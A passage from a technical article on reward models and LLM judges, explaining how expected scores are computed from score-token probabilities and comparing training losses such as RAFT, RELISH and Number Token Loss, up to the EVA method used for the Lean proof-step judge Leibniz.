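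The proof above assumes that the model's probabilities are right, which probably explains the difference. If a judge is too generous with every response, its mean is too high, and averaging more answers won't correct it. Fine-tuning on human ratings brings the probabilities closer to how annotators rate, so the mean becomes a better estimate.

### When written digits match a regression head

There is also good evidence that models can write accurate numbers. In *Decoding-based Regression*, Song and Bahri (2025) accept that cross-entropy ignores numeric distance, but show that a network trained with it can match ordinary regression heads. They gave several networks the same main body and different output parts. One part output a single number, much like a value head. Another was a one-layer transformer that wrote the number digit by digit and made up less than 10% of the network.

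On synthetic functions with five input variables, the digit writer's rank correlation with the true values was 0.896, compared with 0.891 for the single-number head. With twenty variables, the single-number head had the higher correlation, 0.868 compared with 0.861. On real-world tables with up to 10,000 training examples, the digit writer did better on most tasks.

The way they write numbers helps explain this. In one version, they rescale every number to lie between 0 and 1 and write it with a fixed number of digits, such as binary digits. On a scale from 1 to 5, a rating of 3.8 becomes 0.7, which starts with the binary digits 1, 0, 1, 1. The first digit places the rating in the upper half of the scale, between 3 and 5. The second places it between 3 and 4, the third between 3.5 and 4, and the fourth between 3.75 and 4. Each digit shows which half of the remaining range contains the rating,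 so nearby numbers usually share their first few digits. Numbers on either side of a boundary are exceptions, as with 2.99 and 3.01, which differ from the first digit on. More digits give a finer scale but require more data, because each extra digit doubles the number of intervals among which the model must learn to divide probability.

Chen and colleagues found a similar result on their 100 tasks. The average error was 0.556 for a single-number head, 0.544 for a histogram head and 0.533 for the mean of 128 answers from a model that writes digits. The median of the same answers had an error of 0.548, slightly worse than the histogram head's. The digit-writing model therefore beat the histogram head only with the mean, which is in theory the best choice for squared error.

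*Regression Language Models for Code* (Akhauri, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger advantage for writing digits. Its models read a program or a description of a neural network and predict a measurement, such as memory use or accuracy. In one experiment, the researchers trained on three groups of neural networks and tested on 512 networks from one of those groups. The model that wrote its predictions as digits had a rank correlation of 0.800. A regression head trained with squared error reached 0.717 when they first rescaled each dataset's values to between 0 and 1, and 0.478 when they didn't.

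The 0.478 is weak evidence about reward models because the three groups had values of roughly 80 to 100, around 50, and 0 to 1, and squared error is very sensitive to differences in scale. Ratings normally come on one known scale, so 0.717 is the fairer comparison. The digit writer still does better by a clear margin, but this is only one test on one kind of data.

These models also have advantages that a language model prompted to rate a response usually lacks, most clearly number-specific tokenisation. Song and Bahri use a separate token for each digit and block any token that wouldn't form a valid number, and they say that ordinary language models only approximate this setup. Akhauri and colleagues write 72.5 as a sign, an exponent and the digits 7, 2 and 5. In their tests on programs in many languages, the rank correlation was 0.747 with digit tokens and 0.654 with the ordinary tokeniser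 when the part that writes the number started from random weights. Starting from pretrained weights narrowed the gap, to 0.744 and 0.698.

Training data is another advantage, though the amount differs greatly between the two papers. Akhauri and colleagues had about 7.4 million programs from one source alone and around 520,000 neural networks. Su and Lease object that methods of this kind need massive proprietary datasets, which are impractical for most applications, but Song and Bahri's real-world tasks had at most 10,000 training examples, and the digit writer sometimes beat the single-number head with only about ten. Each example still had a number from the task as its label, whereas a prompted judge may have seen no ratings from the task.

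Akhauri and colleagues prompted GPT-5-Thinking, then a flagship model, to make the same predictions without such training. Its results improved as they added examples to the prompt, up to about fifty, but stayed below those of the much smaller trained model on all four datasets. With no examples, its predictions of memory use for one set of Python programs were negatively correlated with the true values.

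Neither paper relies on a single written number. Akhauri and colleagues take the mean or median of several sampled answers, and Song and Bahri treat the choice of average as a setting to tune for each application. Their success is therefore evidence that a model's distribution over written numbers can be accurate, which is the assumption behind RAIL.

Song and Bahri found that when the format allows numbers of any size, a model can occasionally write an enormous number by getting an early token wrong, and a few such outliers can ruin the mean of its samples. The error grows with more samples because outliers become more likely to appear. The median is more robust. Training the model to write each number several times, then taking a majority vote on each digit, also reduced the error. A judge that rates responses from 1 to 5 can't produce such outliers, and because its score is a single token,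 a developer can compute the expected score without sampling.

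## How is a continuous score read from integer tokens?

A judge that writes an integer score has already computed everything the expected score needs. The calculation has four steps:

1. Find the position just before the score token.
2. Take the logits of the allowed scores there and ignore the rest of the vocabulary.
3. Apply softmax to those logits alone.
4. Multiply each score by its probability and add up the results.

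If zᵢ is the logit for score i, and every sum runs over the allowed scores only, then

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

expected score = Σᵢ i·pᵢ

Suppose a judge assigns logits of 0, 1, 3, 4 and 2 to the scores from 1 to 5.

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logit | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | |
| *e* to the power of the logit | 1.00 | 2.72 | 20.09 | 54.60 | 7.39 | 85.79 |
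| Probability | 0.012 | 0.032 | 0.234 | 0.636 | 0.086 | 1 |
| Score × probability | 0.012 | 0.063 | 0.702 | 2.546 | 0.431 | 3.75 |

The judge writes "4", but its expected score is 3.75. *TrustJudge* (2025) traces many inconsistencies between judges' scores to this difference, because very different distributions can have the same most probable score. Different distributions can also have the same expected score. The egg answer's was 3.75 too, with a probability of only 0.56 on "4" and more on "5" than here. But expected scores tie exactly far less often than written scores.

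### Finding the right position

A language model predicts each token from the hidden state one position earlier. If the "4" is token 812 of the text, its logits are at position 811. Critiques vary in length, so a program has to search for this position.

Ji and colleagues have their model end its output with three named fields in a fixed format, for logic, alignment with the proof state, and clarity. A program finds the digit after each field name, converts its place in the text into a token position, and subtracts one to get the position where the model predicts that digit. Mistakes here are easy to miss because, for example, a program that doesn't subtract one reads the predictions for the comma after the digit, and the softmax still returns five probabilities that add up to one.

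When a judge doesn't follow a fixed format, Wang, Zhang and Choi read the score from the last position where the score tokens together have more than half of the probability. If there is no such position, they give the response the lowest score. When they run an open model without a critique, they avoid the search by starting the judge's answer themselves with words such as "Rating A:", so the next token should be the score.

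### Temperature and discarded probability

Before applying softmax, a developer can divide the logits by a number called the temperature. A temperature below 1 moves probability towards the most likely score, and one above 1 spreads it more evenly across the scores. In the worked example, the expected score is 3.89 at a temperature of 0.5 and 3.53 at a temperature of 2. It approaches the written 4 as the temperature falls towards zero, and the middle of the scale, 3, as the temperature rises.

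Temperature can also change which response ranks higher. Suppose a second response has probabilities of 0.45 for "3", 0.30 for "4" and 0.25 for "5". At a temperature of 1, its expected score is 3.80, above the first response's 3.75. At 0.5, its expected score drops to 3.61, below the first response's 3.89. Ji and colleagues use a temperature of 1, as do Wang, Zhang and Choi.

Applying softmax to the allowed scores alone gives the same result as taking their probabilities in the full vocabulary and dividing each by their total. The division discards that total, so five digits that share 95% of the probability can have the same expected score as five that share 5%, although in the second case the model was probably about to write something else, such as a space or a refusal. Ji and colleagues see this as an advantage because the score is always well defined. Losing the total is also a good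 reason to record it separately and check the cases where it is low.

Some of the missing probability may belong to other tokens with the same meaning. "Yes", "yes" and "Yes" with a space in front are often separate tokens. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which studies how to check whether a language model's reasoning is correct, therefore adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that express each verdict before dividing.

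### One token per score

The method assumes that each score is a single token. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rated text from 0 to 100, but a check before the main experiment showed that its first token was almost always a single digit. The method would have read an 85 as an 8, and every response would have failed the study's minimum for coherence without any error message. The researchers used written scores instead and accepted that these would be round numbers.

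Even a scale from 1 to 10 is risky, because some tokenisers split "10" into "1" and "0". Wang, Zhang and Choi's main experiments use a scale from 1 to 9. A developer who needs longer numbers can calculate the probability of each complete number from its tokens, but this usually takes extra passes through the model.

### Working through an interface

Companies that offer models over the internet often return log-probabilities for only the most likely tokens, and no logits. Softmax can use these log-probabilities in place of the logits, because its result depends only on the differences between its inputs, and those differences are the same for both.

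The limit on the number of tokens returned matters more. In Wang, Zhang and Choi's experiments, OpenAI's interface returned the 20 most likely tokens. Any other token must have a probability below 5%, and usually has one far lower, so little probability is lost on a five-point scale. But on a scale from 1 to 99, the score tokens returned for GPT-4o on RewardBench had a total probability of only 0.88 when the judge wrote no critique, compared with more than 0.99 when it wrote one.

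If an interface returns no log-probabilities, the developer can average several sampled answers, as in RAIL. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that this average correlated better with human ratings than the single greedy answer did, typically by 0.02 to 0.07. But the sampled average only estimates the mean, which token probabilities give exactly in one pass. In the worked example, a single answer has a standard deviation of 0.70, so the average of 16 answers has a standard error of about 0.18. Even with 100 answers, the standard error is 0.07, which is too large to separate 3.75 from 3.80.

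### P(Yes) is a linear head

The expected score is more closely related to a value head than the two formats suggest. Each logit is the weighted sum of the hidden state h with one row of the output layer. If U_yes and U_no are the rows for "Yes" and "No", then the probability of "Yes" among those two tokens is

P(Yes) = exp(U_yes·h) / (exp(U_yes·h) + exp(U_no·h))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(U_yes·h) gives

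P(Yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U_yes − U_no)·h)) = σ((U_yes − U_no)·h)

The difference U_yes − U_no is a list of weights, like u in the value head's formula u·h + b. P(Yes) is therefore a linear head with b = 0, built from pretrained weights and passed through a sigmoid. The sigmoid increases with its input, so ranking responses by P(Yes) gives the same order as ranking them by the weighted sum inside it. For the same reason, temperature can't change the ranking when there are only two tokens.

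Two practical differences remain. First, the hidden state comes from the end of a judging prompt, so a developer can change what the score measures by changing the question. Second, the sigmoid squeezes large values together. Weighted sums of 5 and 7 become probabilities of 0.993 and 0.999, while an ordinary value head would keep the gap of 2. To recover the gap, a developer can use the log-odds, log(P(Yes) / P(No)), which equal (U_yes − U_no)·h exactly.

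With five score tokens, the expected score depends on five weighted sums of the hidden state. It always stays between 1 and 5, and it isn't linear. A small increase in the logit for score i changes the expected score at a rate of

pᵢ × (i − expected score)

In the worked example, raising the logit for "3" lowers the expected score at a rate of 0.234 × 0.75, or about 0.18, because 3 is below the current mean of 3.75. For a poor response with an expected score of 1.5, raising the same logit would raise the expected score. In a linear head, each weighted sum always changes the reward in the same direction. Expected scores also move slowly near the ends of the scale. For example, when almost all the probability is on "5", the rate is close to zero for every token.

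Two-token probabilities can also be combined across a longer text. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) place a "+" or "−" after each step of a mathematical solution and calculate how probable each mark is, counting only those two tokens. Suppose "+" has probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6 after three steps. The probability that the first error is in step 2 is then 0.9 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.63, compared with 0.10 for step 1, 0.11 for step 3 and 0.16 for no error. They use such scores, calculated over several solutions at once, to train a separate reward model without human labels. The trained model located first errors up to 15 percentage points more accurately than the original model's token probabilities did when each solution was judged separately.

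### A robot's reward from one token

*TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to robots. It shows a video-language model a recording of a robot and a statement that the robot completes a certain task, then asks whether the statement is true. The reward is the log-probability of "True". Scoring longer and longer portions of the video gives a curve of the robot's progress.

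They compared this with GVL, an earlier method in which the model writes a progress value for each frame. The table shows the average rank correlation between the scores and the frames' chronological order. ManiRewardBench is their own collection of robot videos, and Open X-Embodiment combines datasets from many laboratories.

| Model | Videos | Written values | Log-probability of "True" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
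| Qwen3-VL-8B | ManiRewardBench | 0.316 | 0.942 |
| Molmo2-8B | ManiRewardBench | −0.003 | 0.619 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Open X-Embodiment | 0.218 | 0.874 |
| Molmo2-8B | Open X-Embodiment | −0.019 | 0.525 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Open X-Embodiment | 0.572 | 0.430 |

The log-probability from Qwen3-VL-8B also did slightly better than Robometer-4B, a reward model trained on robot data that reached 0.858 and 0.838 on the two collections. The exception is Gemini, whose interface forces the prompt into a chat format. Chen and colleagues found that chat formatting could also substantially weaken the method on open models.

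The output format doesn't explain the whole gap in the table. GVL shuffles the frames and requires a number for every one, which is harder than judging a video in its proper order. A score that just rose as the video went on would also get a perfect correlation. Chen and colleagues therefore paired 150 videos of successful attempts with the wrong instructions. The average reward fell from −1.68 to −5.04, so the model was responding to the task as well as the elapsed time.

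To detect success, Chen and colleagues subtract the log-probability of "False" from that of "True". This leaves exactly (U_true − U_false)·h, which is a linear head, whereas the log-probability of "True" alone is not, because its denominator includes the whole vocabulary. They measure how much this margin grows during the video and combine it with a similar margin between "Yes" and "No". With Qwen3-VL-8B, a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 93.9% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Robometer's trained success head.

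### How much the mean helps

*ALMA* (Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues, 2024) reported an early, large gain from using the expected score. After fine-tuning on 4,000 human ratings from 0 to 10, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model reached 66.9% accuracy on RewardBench with integer scores and 84.6% with the expected score. The size of that gain may depend on how the evaluation counted ties. Before fine-tuning, the same model scored 49.2% with integers, slightly below chance, which suggests that ties counted as errors.

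Wang, Zhang and Choi's much broader comparison gave half a point for a tie, and the mean beat the mode in 92 of 120 cases. The judges were GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, which its developers trained specifically for judging. They were tested on RewardBench's four categories and on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions with human preferences, from which the researchers kept the 1,132 pairs where all the annotators agreed. Each judge rated responses one at a time, rated two in the same prompt, and named the better of two, and did each task with and without a short critique. The four judges, five test sets and six setups make 120 cases.

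Two thirds of those comparisons change both how the score is read and when the results from different orders are combined. When the judges rated two responses together or named the better one, the researchers presented each pair in both orders. They took the mode for each order and then combined the results, but for the mean they combined the probabilities first. In a separate test where Llama named the better response, combining the probabilities first raised the mode's accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%, almost the same as the mean's 73.2%. For this kind of judging, the main benefit came from combining the probabilities before choosing a verdict.

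The comparison is cleaner when judges rate one response at a time. The table gives accuracy without a critique, in percent.

| Judge | RewardBench: mode | RewardBench: mean | MT-Bench: mode | MT-Bench: mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 84.0 | 88.0 | 80.5 | 83.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2 | 79.3 | 71.9 | 81.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7 | 72.1 | 66.2 | 74.0 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0 | 75.2 | 73.5 | 81.6 |

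Ties explain nearly all of this gain. On RewardBench, GPT-4o's most probable scores tied in 17% of pairs and Llama's in 35%. In those pairs, the mean picked the better response 72% and 69% of the time, while a tie counts as 50%. Using the mean to break ties therefore adds about 0.17 × 22 = 3.7 points for GPT-4o and 0.35 × 19 = 6.7 points for Llama, close to the actual gains of 4.0 and 7.1. In the other pairs, the most probable score and the mean were almost equally accurate.

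Using a finer scale, from 1 to 99, made GPT-4o's most probable scores tie slightly more often, in 20% of pairs, and lowered its accuracy to 81.7%. Judges give round numbers more probability. On MT-Bench, when GPT-4o wrote a critique first, it gave a typical multiple of 5 a probability of 0.036 and a neighbouring number only 0.002. The mean rounded to the nearest integer tied in just 3% of pairs and reached 86.5% accuracy.

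Newer models also use only some of the scores available to them. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg had GPT-5 write scores from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different values, and 66.5% of the comparisons between similar responses ended in a tie. When GPT-5 compared tied responses directly, it almost always chose one, and its choice matched the reference preference 78.5% of the time. So GPT-5 could often tell responses apart even when it had given them the same score.

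### Scores that penalise risk

Wang, Zhang and Choi also tested scores that penalise a chance of low quality. One is the mean minus the lower semi-deviation, which resembles the standard deviation but counts only the scores below the mean. In the worked example, the semi-deviation is 0.56, so the score falls from 3.75 to 3.19. A response with the same mean but a smaller chance of being bad would lose less.

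Subtracting the semi-deviation raised accuracy on RewardBench from 88.0% to 88.4% for GPT-4o and from 79.3% to 79.9% for Llama. On MT-Bench it made almost no difference. A cruder version uses the first percentile, so a response gets a low score if there is even a 1% chance that it deserves one. This version was more accurate than the mode on both benchmarks but less accurate than the mean. Subtracting the semi-deviation is easy to try, but the evidence that it helps is weak.

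### Narrower distributions after a critique

The mean helps less when the judge writes a critique first, because the scores are less spread out and the mean is closer to the mode. On RewardBench, with scores rescaled to 0–1, writing a critique reduced the average standard deviation from 0.103 to 0.039 for GPT-4o and from 0.101 to 0.060 for Llama.

The probabilities narrow because they are conditional on the critique. A judge might write either a harsh critique or a kind one, but once it has written one, the score usually agrees with it. The probabilities then no longer reflect the uncertainty about which critique to write. To recover that uncertainty, a developer would have to sample several critiques and average their expected scores. Yasunaga and colleagues considered this too computationally demanding, and their judge writes no critique.

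In Wang, Zhang and Choi's experiments, the mean was more accurate without a critique in 30 of the 40 comparisons where judges gave ratings. When judges rated responses one at a time on RewardBench, dropping the critique raised the mean's accuracy by an average of 6.5 points and the mode's by 1.4. But the smaller judges needed the critique to name the better of two responses. Without it, Prometheus's accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4%. These results come from one prompt per setting and short explanations, so they are weak evidence about models trained to reason at length before judging.

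### Newer judges

All four of those judges are now old, and the GPT-4o version dates from August 2024. The best later replication is *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026), whose six judges include the newer Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B and Ministral-3-8B. *JudgeMoE* compared expected and written scores on summaries, conversations, reasoning, translations and general helpfulness. The expected score correlated better with human ratings in most of the usable runs.

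They also tried five scales, from 1–3 to 1–100, and each worked best for at least one combination of judge and dataset, so a developer has to test the scale as well as the method of reading the score. When Liu and colleagues trained a small network to combine the six judges, its average rank correlation with human ratings was 0.263 using only the written scores, 0.310 using only the expected scores and 0.367 using both. The written scores therefore add information that the expected scores lack.

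The largest of these judges has 12 billion parameters. The gain has not been tested on the strongest current models, and Lukasik and colleagues' PaLM-2 results give some reason to expect a smaller gain there.

### Are the probabilities calibrated?

The main objection to the expected score is that token probabilities may not be calibrated. If they were, annotators would give a 4 to about 60% of the responses for which the judge assigns "4" a probability of 0.6. The proof that the mean minimises squared error depends on calibration, as Liu and colleagues note in their version of the proof.

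Recent evidence suggests that judges' token probabilities often don't match actual preferences. Landesberg compared the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B" with the actual preferences in 490 pairs. When the judge's probability for A was above 0.8, the average probability was 0.98, but A was better only 61% of the time. When it was below 0.2, the average was 0.03, but A was better 31% of the time. Across five ranges of probability, the average error was 0.27. Asking the judge to write down the probability that A was better reduced the error to 0.12.

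This is a small sample, and it concerns verdicts rather than ratings. But other tests had similar results. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) examined fourteen models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, and found overconfidence to be a general problem. In *TOPReward*, successful robot attempts received an average reward of −1.68, which corresponds to a probability of only about 19% for "True". Some of the remaining probability may have been on tokens other than "False".

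Judges can also favour particular numbers. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) asked for coherence scores from 2 to 6, and Llama models tended to write 4 while Qwen2.5 models tended to write 2. Such a bias can change the ranking of responses as well as their scores. If a judge always adds 1 to the logit for "4", a response with equal probabilities of "4" and "5" drops from 4.50 to 4.27. Another response, with probabilities of 0.3 for "3" and 0.7 for "5", stays at 4.40 and moves ahead of it.

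The probabilities contain some information about uncertainty. Wang, Zhang and Choi compared the spread of GPT-4o's scores with the disagreement among human annotators on the HelpSteer2 dataset. The rank correlation was 0.24 for helpfulness and 0.36 for correctness, but about zero for complexity and verbosity. For helpfulness, GPT-4o's full distribution was closer to the distribution of human ratings than its mean or most probable score was.

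The hidden state may contain better information than the score tokens provide. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) trained a linear probe, which is the same thing as a value head, to predict from the hidden state whether a judgement was right. The probe's probabilities were better calibrated than those of the other methods tested. Since P(Yes) is also a sigmoid of a linear function of the hidden state, this suggests that the pretrained rows for "Yes" and "No" aren't always the best weights for judging.

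Poor calibration distorts rankings less than it distorts scores. A judge that turns every 0.7 into 0.95 and every 0.6 into 0.9 is overconfident but keeps the responses in the right order. The expected score can therefore beat the written score on benchmarks that count correct choices, even when its probabilities are wrong. The written score also comes from the same flawed distribution, and it lacks the information that would break ties.

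The objection is much stronger when a developer needs the number itself, for example to filter data by a fixed threshold. Fitting a rising curve from expected scores to human ratings can correct scores that are too high or too low overall. But Landesberg proves that this correction never changes the order of the responses, so it can't repair a ranking that a bias toward "4" has already distorted.

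## How is a model trained so that its expected score is accurate?

Training can repair a wrong ranking, which a correction applied afterwards can't, because training changes the logits themselves. The cross-entropy loss, the obvious choice for fine-tuning the model on human ratings, depends only on the probability of one token, while the developer will use an average over all the score tokens.

Lukasik, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Better Autoregressive Regression with LLMs via Regression-Aware Fine-Tuning*, put the loss on the average instead. Their method, regression-aware fine-tuning or RAFT, comes from the group that proposed RAIL, and it uses in training the same mean that RAIL uses at inference. If E is the expected score and y is the annotator's rating, the loss for one response is

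loss = (E − y)²

### What the loss does to each logit

Raising the logit zᵢ increases pᵢ at a rate of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and lowers every other probability pⱼ at a rate of pᵢpⱼ. Multiplying each change by its score and adding up gives

∂E/∂zᵢ = i·pᵢ − pᵢ·Σⱼ j·pⱼ = pᵢ(i − E)

The squared error changes with E at a rate of 2(E − y), so by the chain rule the gradient for the logit of score i is

2(E − y)·pᵢ·(i − E)

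Training moves each logit against its gradient. If E is too low, the logits of scores above E rise and those of scores below E fall. If E is too high, the reverse happens. The correction to logit i grows with the error and with the distance between score i and E. It also scales with pᵢ, so the logit of a very improbable token hardly moves.

The cross-entropy gradient is pᵢ − 1 for the correct token and pᵢ for every other token. The judge in the earlier example has an expected score of 3.75. If the annotator's rating is 4.4, it rounds to a text label of "4".

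| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | 0.012 | 0.032 | 0.234 | 0.636 | 0.086 |
| Gradient of the squared error | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.23 | −0.20 | −0.14 |
| Gradient of the cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.23 | −0.36 | 0.09 |

The two losses push the first four logits in the same directions but push the logit for "5" in opposite directions. Squared error raises it because more weight on "5" would move the current mean up toward 4.4, while cross-entropy lowers it because "5" is not the target token.

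Squared error on the mean gives only a weak correction when the model is confidently wrong. Suppose the model gives "1" a probability of 0.999 and "5" a probability of 0.001, but the annotator's rating is 5. The squared-error gradient for the logit of "5" is only about −0.03, compared with almost −1 for cross-entropy. This is one argument for using both losses.

### Why the average goes inside the square

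A developer could instead penalise each possible score for its own distance from the rating, and then average the penalties. That average splits into two parts:

Σᵢ pᵢ(i − y)² = (E − y)² + variance of the model's scores

The second part penalises spreading probability over more than one score. If the rating is 3.8, putting all the probability on "4" gives a loss of 0.04, while putting 0.2 on "3" and 0.8 on "4" gives a loss of 0.16, even though the mean is exactly 3.8. Lukasik and colleagues prove that this loss is lowest when all the probability is on one token, so the model learns to round the rating.

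RAFT avoids this problem because its loss is lowest when the expected score equals the true mean rating. This holds as long as the allowed scores include the lowest and highest possible ratings, since a mixture of those two can produce any value in between. On sentence similarity with Gemma-2 9B, the root mean squared error was 0.40 with RAFT and 0.98 with the alternative. Rounding alone would raise RAFT's error only to about 0.49, so the alternative probably also made training harder in other ways.

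### How much the new loss adds

The main experiments used Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters to predict star ratings for three categories of Amazon reviews and similarity scores for pairs of sentences. The table averages the root mean squared error over the eight combinations of model and dataset.

| Training | How the prediction is read | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | Written number | 0.77 |
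| Cross-entropy | Mean | 0.68 |
| Squared error | Separate head | 0.51 |
| RAFT | Mean | 0.49 |

About a third of the improvement from 0.77 to 0.49 comes from reading the mean as the score, and the rest comes from changing the loss. The second row separates the two effects because it uses the old loss with the new way of reading the score.

The gap between RAFT and cross-entropy may overstate RAFT's advantage, though. Fine-tuning Gemma-2 27B on 10,000 music reviews with cross-entropy reduced its error only from 1.26 to 1.23, which suggests something went wrong in training that baseline. On sentence similarity, where cross-entropy worked better, RAFT's advantage over the second row was only 0.02 or 0.03.

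RAFT's advantage over a separate head is also small. It had a lower error in seven of the eight combinations and tied in the other. But the head had a lower error with Gemma-2 27B on music reviews, at 0.47 against 0.49, and the two methods were nearly level when used with the smallest PaLM-2 model, at 0.61 and 0.62. On MovieLens, a set of film ratings with about 800,000 training examples, RAFT's error was 0.89 and the head's was 0.91.

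Lukasik and colleagues attribute RAFT's advantage over the head to pretraining, because RAFT keeps the pretrained model's output layer. When they started Gemma-2 2B from random weights, RAFT's error on one set of reviews was 1.85 and the head's was 0.94. RAFT also starts from a better position, because its prediction before any training is the same as RAIL's, and it needed fewer steps than the head to reach its best result.

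The pretrained meaning of the digits seems to matter less than this explanation suggests, since training can evidently assign new values to most tokens. On the same reviews, the error was 0.47 with the ordinary digits, 0.48 with the digits reversed (so that "1" counted as 5, "2" as 4 and so on) and 0.48 with the letters "a" to "e". Only the names of months did badly, with an error of 0.83, and mostly with the smaller model.

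The reversed digits also show that RAFT doesn't train the model to write sensible text. A model can have an accurate expected score even when the digit it would write means the opposite of what a reader assumes. If developers want to show people the written score or a critique, they need another loss to keep the text sensible.

### A head that uses every token

Su and Lease built *RELISH* as an alternative that never uses token probabilities. Their head starts from one learned vector and compares it with the hidden states of all the tokens, not just the last. It averages the hidden states, giving more weight to those that match the vector best, and a small network uses the result to update the vector. After three rounds, a linear layer turns the vector into a score.

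The language model itself stays frozen, so training adjusts only 3.4 to 3.7 million parameters. Their version of RAFT trains 21 to 134 million, using LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and adds small trainable matrices to them. The table shows averages over the same four models and six datasets as their tests of RAIL, with error as a percentage of each rating scale.

| Method | Correlation | Error |
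| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear head, frozen model | 0.444 | 23.1% |
| Multi-layer head, frozen model | 0.563 | 17.8% |
| Cross-entropy, written number | 0.572 | 18.9% |
| Cross-entropy, mean | 0.618 | 17.9% |
| RAFT | 0.661 | 15.7% |
| *RELISH* | 0.729 | 12.6% |

In both Su and Lease's tests and Lukasik and colleagues' tests, training on the mean worked better than training with cross-entropy and taking the mean afterwards. But an ordinary head nearly matched RAFT in Lukasik and colleagues' tests, while the simple heads were far behind in Su and Lease's.

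The likely reason is that the groups trained their heads differently. Lukasik and colleagues updated the whole model along with the head. Su and Lease put their simple heads on a frozen model, or on one fine-tuned with cross-entropy to write numbers. They didn't test the usual value head, where squared error trains the head and the backbone together, so the 0.444 is a poor guide to how an ordinary reward model would do.

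The comparison between *RELISH* and RAFT is more informative, since *RELISH* did better without changing the language model. Part of its advantage came from the Huber loss, which grows more slowly than squared error when errors are large. But even with squared error, its correlation on five of the datasets was 0.742, compared with RAFT's 0.715.

But the datasets may favour *RELISH*. Three of the six use a scale from 0 to 100, where RAFT averaged over candidate scores such as "40" and "100" that can take more than one token. Su and Lease describe the improvements on sentence similarity, where the scales end at 5, as generally modest. RAFT did better with few labels, and *RELISH* had the higher correlation only with at least 512 training examples on one similarity dataset and at least 1,024 on a set of Chinese translations.

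Su and Lease also object that RAFT confuses uncertainty with low quality. Lukasik and colleagues don't rescale the score probabilities to add up to one, so any probability on other tokens counts as a score of zero. If 10% of the probability goes to other tokens, a 3.8 becomes a 3.42. The objection is correct in principle, but when Lukasik and colleagues tried rescaling, the error stayed at 0.63 for a small PaLM-2 model and 0.53 for a larger one. The model apparently learns to compensate during training. It can even use the probability on other tokens to lower its score. When "5" was the only score token, the prediction was five times that token's probability, and the error on the reviews was still 0.48.

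Neither paper tested reward models for chatbot responses. *RELISH* can't replace a judge that writes an explanation of its score, because the head outputs only a number. Su and Lease leave adding a written rationale to future work.

### Adding the penalty to ordinary training

To keep the model's ability to generate text, a developer can train it with cross-entropy and add a numeric penalty. In *Regress, Don't Guess*, Zausinger, Pennig and colleagues (2024) add Number Token Loss, with a default weight of 0.3. One version of this loss multiplies each wrong number's probability by its distance from the correct number. The other penalises the squared error of each number token's expected value, which they point out is the same idea as RAFT.

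They prefer the distance penalty because the squared penalty can be zero for a bad prediction. If the correct digit is 4, a model that puts half its probability on "0" and half on "8" has a mean of 4, so its squared penalty is zero. On a large set of mathematics questions, a small T5 model answered 64% correctly with cross-entropy alone, 72% with the squared penalty added and 75% with the distance penalty added. On a regression task, adding the distance penalty reduced the error by about 10% and matched the performance of a regression head.

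The method also helps newer models. *HouseholdBench* (2026), which tests predictions of household economic behaviour, found that adding the distance penalty to fine-tuning improved results on both numeric and probability questions.

When ratings from 1 to 5 include decimals, the distance penalty rounds the score. If the rating is 3.8 and the allowed tokens are integers, the penalty is lowest, at 0.2, when all the probability is on "4". Squared error on the mean can reproduce 3.8 exactly, so it suits continuous ratings better, even though it doesn't prevent strange distributions as the distance penalty does.

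### Expected Value Alignment

Ji and colleagues apply this combination to Leibniz, a reward model that writes critiques, and call the method Expected Value Alignment (EVA). Leibniz rates proposed proof steps in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Lean ultimately determines whether a proof is valid, so Leibniz is used to pick out promising steps before that check.

The model reads the current state of the proof and a proposed step, then writes a critique followed by three integer scores from 1 to 5 in JSON, a standard format of named fields. The logic score rates the reasoning, the alignment score rates whether it applies to the current goal, and the clarity score rates how well it is expressed. In one example, a proposal uses the Pythagorean theorem to prove that n × n is positive when n is positive. The reasoning sounds mathematical but is irrelevant to the goal, so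 the logic score should be moderate and the alignment score low. Ji and colleagues present this as the intended behaviour and do not report the scores Leibniz gave.

Experts wrote the critiques for training and rated each proposal on a continuous scale from 1.0 to 5.0. Each rating serves as a label twice. Rounded to an integer, it becomes part of the text that the model learns to write. With its decimals, it becomes the target for the expected score. The total loss is

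L = L_SFT + α·L_EVA

L_SFT is the cross-entropy on the critique and the JSON. L_EVA is the auxiliary regression loss, (E − y)² averaged over the three scores, and α is 0.5. Apart from its decimal targets, L_EVA is the squared version of Number Token Loss applied only to the score tokens. Ji and colleagues don't cite the Number Token Loss work or RAFT, however.

L_EVA also needs the token position of each score in every training example. A program finds the digit's place in the text and converts it to a token position, as it does when reading a score. If the conversion fails or is ambiguous, the program leaves out L_EVA for that example, because a penalty on the wrong token would damage both the score and the text. It generally still keeps L_SFT.

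L_SFT, a cross-entropy over the whole vocabulary, is also the only loss that trains the model to write a digit in the score position. L_EVA doesn't, because E is computed from only the relative probabilities of the five score tokens and is unaffected by how much of the total probability they have. *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* divides these roles between its two losses in the same way.

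### Leibniz's results

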